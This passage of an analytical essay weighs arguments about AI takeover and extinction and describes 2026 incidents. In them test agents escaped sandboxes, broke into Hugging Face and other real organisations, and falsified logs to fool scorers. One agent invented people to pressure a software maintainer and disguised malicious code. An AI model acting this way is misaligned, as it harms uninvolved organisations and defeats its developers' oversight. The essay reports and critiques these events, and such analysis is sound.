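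This is reassuring, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year rather than threefold. With that figure and no other change, the threshold falls to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which the tools were improving, so the latest models may add more per point than the earlier ones did.

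Even if the feedback passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last or spread. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will help most with tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. AI could get much better at these tasks while improving slowly at others, and could stall when the remaining work needed more chips, better data or a kind of judgement that the systems lacked.

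### From intelligence to power

An AI system could be far better than any person at designing AI and still have no factory, army or bank account. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base much of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on this difference between ability and power. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into useful products and from getting people to adopt those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories took about forty years to gain the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were already using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment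 over the previous three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor define *power* as the ability to change one's environment, and they think people's power comes far more from technology than from their brains. They therefore expect a future AI to face organisations that use many other AI systems, rather than unaided humans, and that have, in most cases, never given it control of anything vital. They also expect companies to keep unreliable systems out of important jobs, since a firm would lose money if it lost control of its AI. On this view, society has time to adapt, and governments should concentrate on making it resilient.

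*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in the same month, describes a much faster course. An imaginary company, OpenBrain, automates programming in early 2027, then AI research, and has a superintelligence by the end of that year. The American government fears losing to China, so it does not stop the company. In one ending, the two countries let AI systems build and run a robot economy in special zones, and the systems kill humanity once they no longer need people. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, though a small committee ends up with extraordinary power. El Louadi describes the scenario as a claim that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy people or make them obsolete, which overlooks the second ending.

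In the scenario, slow adoption is not an obstacle because the decisive work would take place inside one company, which can use AI on its own research without customers' approval. Governments racing each other would then voluntarily give AI control of the physical economy. That is possible, but it depends on people abandoning caution just when the stakes are highest, and on robots and factories multiplying much faster than they ever have.

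Early in 2026, its authors graded the predictions they had made for 2025. Progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on track. At that rate, the superintelligence predicted for late 2027 would arrive around the middle of 2029. That is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, but it is little evidence about the most disputed part, the intelligence explosion, which the scenario places in 2027.

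The two camps are closer than they first appear. In a joint article for *Asterisk* in late 2025, members of both agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a very strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how likely it was to arrive soon. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks matters less if the system is seeking power, because it could break into computers or deceive their owners without anyone adopting it.

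### Could an AI kill everyone?

Extinction is harder to bring about than most discussions suggest. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked what it would take to kill every human by nuclear war, an engineered disease or deliberate heating of the climate, and whether an AI could bring that about. They did not try to predict what a superintelligence would think of.

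People are very hard to eliminate because they are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. The RAND team thought that even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. The team could not rule out extinction by disease or by deliberate heating of the planet, but found that either would be immensely difficult. An AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping without being found out, and keep operating after nobody was left to maintain it. Much of this would take a long time, during which people might notice and respond.

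These findings count against the idea that an AI could kill everyone overnight with existing tools. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence that had already acquired factories and robots, as in *AI 2027*. They also concern only extinction, but 800,000 scattered survivors might never rebuild civilisation, and an AI could take all important decisions away from humanity without killing anyone.

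### Chances to stop

Some critics argue that humanity would have plenty of opportunities to prevent a takeover. The psychologist Steven Pinker writes that anyone can imagine an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer, and that the simple solution is "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice that the machines were trying to destroy them and turn the machines off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because malicious people might misuse it.

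In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues develop this into a list of *checkpoints*, stages at which people would see the danger coming and could step in. They note that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting them or changing their environment. An AI cannot yet do any of these on its own. People mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It could manage without people only if machines ran the entire supply chain. Robotics is developing much more slowly than software, and every major step towards a fully automated supply chain would be a checkpoint. Another would come if governments began to give AI control over weapons of mass destruction.

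Swoboda and colleagues divide these checkpoints into those before and those after someone builds a superintelligence. They doubt the later ones would work. A superintelligence could use the routes to power that Carlsmith listed, such as earning money and copying itself to other computers, and it could break into military networks. It might also become so entangled in power grids and banking that turning it off would do great damage.

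An AI that can hack a bank still cannot repair a power station, and Swoboda and colleagues do not explain how it would replace the millions of people who keep its hardware running. But dependence on human labour protects people less than Richards and colleagues suppose. Farmers depend on their cattle but still control them. Similarly, an AI that needed workers would have a reason to keep some people alive, but not to leave them free or in charge.

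Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and everyone able to build it would have to hold back. Recognising the danger is difficult because new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. Getting everyone to hold back faces the same obstacle as the ban Cappelen and colleagues considered, since whoever continues may profit. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called in 2023 for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory joined. Some developers did interrupt parts of their own work after incidents in 2026.

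If progress is gradual, the most useful checkpoints may fall between these two stages, when AI is capable enough to do harm but people can still overrule it. A system planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would behave well during that time. Companies would probably keep automating mines, ports and chip factories because it was profitable, and each step could look like an ordinary business decision. People could stop at any step, as Richards and colleagues point out, but they would need a way to tell which one made human labour dispensable.

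## What do the incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the computers of real organisations that had no connection to the tests and that nobody had chosen as targets. The known damage was small, but the incidents show that capable agents can break the limits set on a task when those limits conflict with completing it, and that people can take a long time to notice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

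Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a secret called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. The agents ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI's public products have, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do.

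Two months earlier, in May, agents in training runs had started leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A team at the company saw some of this activity in late May, along with forbidden internet access, but the people who led the response to a later security problem did not know how significant the activity was. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Engineers closed some security holes, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests. The rebuild inadvertently erased the messages.

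By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two researchers from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents took charge and assigned work to others.

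On 10 July an agent found login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet. The next day agents discovered previously unknown flaws in the company's systems and used them to run their own commands on its servers. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the company, the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

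Agents then went back to attacking OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found them after a security alert on 19 July. On 20 July, the company connected them to the attack on Hugging Face, which had announced the break-in four days earlier.

### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to pass the test, and many had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

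Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They set out to fool the scorer and to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked. In fact, OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting what they already had.

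Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system relied on each agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
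| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In the chains of thought that Wijk and colleagues read, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. Some also questioned in writing whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped. One agent acknowledged the problem and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These records do not support the earlier claim in Fortune (2026), published in late July, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The Fortune article also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent had been mapping out what it could do and behaving fairly cautiously.

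A few agents refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a real person). Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The agents rarely seemed to be hiding from people. They worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained fake entries, but the known fakes were small tests meant to help them fool the automated scorer.

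These findings have limits. A chain of thought may not show what drives a model's behaviour. Three people could not read all the material, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

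### Anthropic's models and the UK tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations in six of those runs. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests had left a connection open. A model that came across a real company therefore had some reason to treat it as part of the exercise.

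The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs but carried on, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

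Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. In September the company disclosed a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. Agents took a total of 19 such actions in 10 of the runs.

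Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The difference between models is large, but the nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone questioned the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems. AISI found no resulting harm, though it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI could not tell whether, or when, the agent understood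 that the people were real.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and later reports

In September, OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which it rated as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But later that month the company shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), that version had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

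The decision shows that a company can find such a fault before release and give up a launch because of it. It also shows how difficult the fault is to fix. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was working hard to keep its models within bounds, and its newest model still did not reliably stay within them.

OpenAI's favourable rating of GPT-6 Astra has another weakness. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model behaved better in tests but was harder to monitor through its chain of thought. Wijk and colleagues relied on chain-of-thought evidence, as do many of OpenAI's new safeguards.

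Reports since then suggest that the published cases are only part of the total. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure means little unless we know how serious the incidents were. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which it had made public. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claim. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says all large developers face such risks.

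People have also begun to suspect AI of causing computer failures when there is no evidence that it did. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) describes failures in November at Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, said a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators and the companies instead pointed to insufficient network capacity, a software bug and the installation of a router.

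### A small-scale version of the predicted danger?

For people who fear an AI takeover, the Hugging Face attack looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents pursued a narrow goal by gathering access, computing resources and allies that nobody had given them. OpenAI found that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and sought whatever might be useful to the group. The company called the incident a "warning shot". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a September essay that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved the same way could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Nothing the agents did in July came close to what he forecast.

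The attack only partly matches the theory. Bostrom expected agents to protect their own existence, but on the message board, agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One received permission to go ahead on the condition that it accept "permadeath". When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents noted this and waited.

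This is reassuring about self-preservation but less so about control. An agent that ruined its own chances in order to help the group was no longer pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it. Carlsmith and Bostrom mostly discuss goals that a system acquires in training or from its designers, but these agents also picked up goals from one another within hours. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls unsanctioned conduct of the kind AISI saw "genie behavior". The image of a genie that grants a wish in a harmful way fits AISI's agent, which was still working on its assigned challenge, better than it fits agents that had abandoned their tasks.

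### Or poor engineering?

Other commentators blame the incidents mainly on carelessness. A Bloomberg editorial, carried in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, attributes them to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can reduce. It adds that AI-enabled hacking has so far relied on traditional methods, used faster or with more sophistication. The Breakthrough Journal essay "p(Doom) Is Stupid" (p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues similarly, but in more detail. It says that OpenAI trained the agents in a way that rewarded undetected cheating, gave them impossible tasks and huge computing budgets, and put them in a poorly secured sandbox. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition.

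Much of this is right. OpenAI found that the settings it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is slightly generous, since the company had improved its monitors knowing what to look for. The methods in Anthropic's cases were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords.

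Isolation is harder than the editorial implies, though. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. California's complaint describes another escape on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

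The Breakthrough Journal essay also says that every prominent incident happened in a setting designed to test a model's limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards. No published case contradicts the claim about released models. But the message boards and the escape that California describes first appeared during ordinary training rather than in such tests. Incidents inside a laboratory matter because many takeover scenarios, including *AI 2027*, begin there.

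The argument for existential risk never required AI to have volition. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would seek power only because power would help it calculate pi. The essay's explanation, that agents learned to cheat because cheating earned rewards and then cheated in new situations, is close to what Carlsmith feared. OpenAI illustrates its account with the same boat-racing program that he used. Since training produced the behaviour, better training might remove it, but behaviour that comes from training can still do harm.

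The essay calls the idea of misalignment incoherent because people apply it both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks the rules to solve a problem. The word does cover both, and the bioweapon case raises hard questions about whose wishes should count. Those questions don't arise in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and the agents' own instructions all ruled it out.

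The developers judge their own incidents differently. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story about the company's technical report. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure and says that it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. That seems fair for the runs in which a model believed its false instructions, but it is too lenient on Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the company was real. The Bloomberg editorial notes that Anthropic also told regulators that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves, so this is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks those risks are.

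Newer models have not been consistently safer so far. According to the editorial, it is somewhat reassuring that newer models often do better than older ones on safety tests. In Anthropic's incidents, the newest model was the only one to stop. But Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, was responsible for nearly all the unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded, and GPT-6.1 Astra was newer than a model that OpenAI had just rated its best aligned.

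The evidence supports the limited conclusion that capable agents will sometimes cross a boundary they recognise to finish a task, and that large numbers of them can cooperate in doing so before their developer notices. None of the published cases shows an agent seeking lasting power over people.

### What would settle the question

If impossible tasks and poor isolation caused the misconduct, it should nearly disappear when tasks are solvable, limits are clear and agents can safely give up. AISI has some evidence against this explanation. A faulty prompt made its challenge look impossible in some runs, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agent to leave real people alone, so clearer limits might still have helped.

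Experiments on training would be more informative. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar episodes. They could also retrain a model without certain parts of the data to see what changes. If the break-ins stopped once developers no longer rewarded cheating, that would strongly support the engineering explanation.

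The case for fearing a takeover would be much stronger if an agent kept acquiring access after finishing its task, hid this from people, or resisted shutdown when resisting did not help with any task. Researchers would have to look for this behavior in models whose reasoning they can still monitor. Otherwise, they might find nothing because the agent had hidden it well.

In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR and three other research groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models sabotage work or conceal their behaviour. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold some material. OpenAI also restricted the investigation of the Hugging Face attack to a period ending on 13 July, which excluded the following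 six days, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

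## How large are the harms to society, and could they add up to an existential one?

AI systems can do serious harm while under human control. When an employer uses one to replace a junior programmer, or a scammer uses one to imitate a relative's voice, the system does what its user wants. Researchers have measured some of these harms carefully and others hardly at all.

### Young workers

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The paper uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare occupations that AI can affect a great deal, such as software development and customer service, with occupations it can affect little. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell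 by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The comparison allowed for changes that affected a whole firm, so company-wide staff cuts would not explain the result. In an August 2026 update, the economists put employment in this group 19% below that of its peers.

The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and other research supports that. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no average effect on pay or hours, and could rule out effects larger than one or two percent.

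Both findings can be true. A firm that keeps its staff but stops hiring beginners changes the average very little, and the Danish data end in 2024. A 19% gap does not mean that 19% of these young people are out of work, since some will have found other jobs. The gap is fairly well measured, but its cause is less certain because interest rates rose and technology companies cut back on hiring in the same years.

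Forecasts of mass unemployment have much weaker support. El Louadi, who considers superintelligence a speculative danger, lists "300M+ jobs at risk" as a current impact of AI. But this figure is a forecast too, because it counts jobs that somebody expects AI to affect.

### Persuasion, fakes and fraud

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that, in experiments, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than changed answers on a questionnaire. In earlier experiments with nearly 77,000 British participants, Hackenburg and others found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate.

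The experiments, though, measure what AI can do to people who have agreed to a conversation and are paying attention. A voter at home can close the chat window. Nobody has shown that AI has decided a national election.

Fabricated intimate images are common enough to show up in ordinary surveys. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in 2024, and about one in 17 said someone had made a fake nude image of them. The evidence on AI fraud consists mostly of striking cases. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which they faked the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Reliable totals are harder to find, partly because victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI.

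### Discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power

Discrimination is easiest to measure when researchers can check a program's decisions against the facts. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues did this for a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program used each patient's expected medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the program rated them as healthier than white patients who were equally sick. Correcting the fault would have raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 18% to 47%. This is an excellent measurement of bias in one program, but that program is much simpler than a chatbot, and the result doesn't give a total for discrimination by AI.

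Governments use AI to watch people, but how this changes what people say and do is much harder to measure. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) says research has documented self-censorship "across multiple societies" in direct correlation with AI surveillance. According to its title, the study she cites is qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Such research can show how people experience being watched, but it cannot establish how common self-censorship is or how closely it follows the spread of AI. She also cites phone hacking by the Greek and Polish governments, which is a real abuse of power but does not depend on AI.

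Few people dispute that a handful of companies control most of the computing power for advanced AI, but their exact share is less clear. El Louadi's table puts it at 90% for four firms, citing in part Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. In the speech he quotes, she was criticizing "three or four companies that answer to no one", not measuring their share. He rates this concentration as the hardest of the observable harms to reduce. Claims about how much lasting power it gives those companies over governments are mostly assertion so far.

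### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to compare these very different harms on one scale. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

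The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective measures. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

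| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Developers or states racing one another | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
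| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within this group means very little, because the averages differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale and each probability is uncertain by several percentage points either way. AI misalignment, the risk at the centre of the takeover argument, was not among the top five, but the experts still gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures.

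"Catastrophe" had a far weaker meaning here than in the argument about extinction. It covered more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Hurricane Katrina would pass the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent, since a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

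With no new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. But the experts did not estimate this combined figure, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring it, because one event could count under several risks. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both of the first two rows.

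The individual figures may also be too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues, and each person rated only the risks in their own field, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. The study is more useful for comparing risks than for predicting catastrophes.

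Practical measures reduce some risks more than others. With them, the risk from racing between developers drops from 16.6% to 7%, while the risk from centralisation of power drops only from 18% to 11%. Inequality and unemployment also stay above 10%. Experts explained that the organisations building AI are often best placed to profit from it and can use those profits to strengthen their position, a problem that safety features inside a model do not address.

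Saeri and colleagues asked experts to name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were named most often, followed by centralisation of power, but no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. The experts did not divide neatly into those worried about machines and those worried about society.

### Many harms and one shock

The Delphi study covered each risk separately, but Kasirzadeh argues that the greater danger may come from how the risks combine. Her *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken the systems society depends on, until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the *decisive* hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe.

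A hypothetical town has ten repair crews, enough to restore its electricity after any normal storm. The town cuts one crew a year, and nothing happens for several years. When three are left, an ordinary storm causes a blackout that lasts for weeks. The storm triggers the blackout, but the underlying cause is the accumulated cuts, each of which would have looked harmless to anyone who studied it on its own.

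Kasirzadeh takes this approach from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one part, such as a faulty trade in a financial market. It spreads to connected parts and grows as they react, as when automated trading programs respond to one another's sales. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. She applies this to the economy, politics and the military, which are closely connected. For example, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance, which it then uses to justify more surveillance.

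To illustrate the hypothesis, she describes a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Plans for a universal basic income have failed because companies resisted the necessary taxes. The world has split into American and Chinese economic blocs. Fakes are so common that people no longer trust news, documents or private messages. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and people censor themselves because they know they may be under surveillance.

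In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to believe officials trying to restore order, and failures in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

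In Kasirzadeh's case, many AI systems each damage some part of society, and society gradually loses its ability to repair itself. None of these systems needs a goal of its own. In the decisive case, a single system causes the damage, reaches almost everything and removes whatever might stop it.

However, the story does not fully illustrate her hypothesis. She says that a "modest perturbation" could start the collapse of a fragile enough society. But the attack in her scenario blacks out three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The background harms are also very large. An economy that has lost 40% of its old jobs, with AI systems that maintain and improve themselves, is much further from today's world than a series of "lower-severity" disruptions suggests.

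### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another slow route, in which nothing has to collapse. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, for example through voting, boycotts and strikes. The more important reason, in their view, is that these institutions cannot function without people.

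In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too. If AI did nearly all the work, ordinary people would lose the wages that give companies a reason to produce what they want. Companies would still have strong reasons to replace workers, because they can copy an AI worker in minutes and run it day and night, and a firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose to faster rivals. Young people would also have less reason to train for work they expected machines to take over, and with fewer trained people, society would need the machines more.

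The argument about governments is similar. Rulers have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so they have had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need enough people to cooperate. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for its administration, police and army could manage without its citizens' cooperation.

Culture has a comparable limit, because an ideology that harms its followers too much disappears when they die out or lose to other groups. AI systems could keep such an ideology alive and spread it without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small, mostly harmless example. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, developers trained later models on that writing, and unrelated models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 could then slip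 into the same character after a few lines of prompting.

These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which would make it harder to protect the remaining workers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but no longer influence where the economy or culture is going. In *absolute disempowerment*, they also struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Extinction could follow, but Kulveit and colleagues would count a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe even without extinction.

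| | Decisive | Accumulative | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | One misaligned superintelligence | Many harms from many AI systems | AI that does most things better or more cheaply than people |
| What happens to institutions | The system overpowers them | They weaken, then fail together | They keep working but stop serving people |
| Signs beforehand | Possibly none | Growing disorder | Possibly rapid economic growth |
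| Why people cannot undo it | The system prevents them | Failures spread faster than repairs | They have nothing left to bargain with |

The accumulative hypothesis and gradual disempowerment call for different protections, so a government that treats them as versions of the same idea, as writers often do, could choose the wrong ones. Better emergency services and a more reliable power grid would help against the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but they would do little about an efficient economy that no longer depended on people.

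There is some early evidence about how people give up judgement to AI, though it concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines "situational disempowerment", in which a chatbot distorts a person's view of reality or leads them to act against their own values. Of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for this. The paper separates this from the permanent loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests a link. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams do better work but reflect human values less well, much of the economy could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be running it.

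### Would people recover, or resist?

Societies have survived combinations of severe shocks. Between 1914 and 1945, the world went through two world wars, the Great Depression, and an influenza pandemic that killed at least 50 million people. Within a few decades, most countries were richer than before. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population without ending European civilisation. Grey and Segerie, who take both slow and sudden AI risks seriously, cite research estimating that the probability of a collapse with no later recovery is extremely low.

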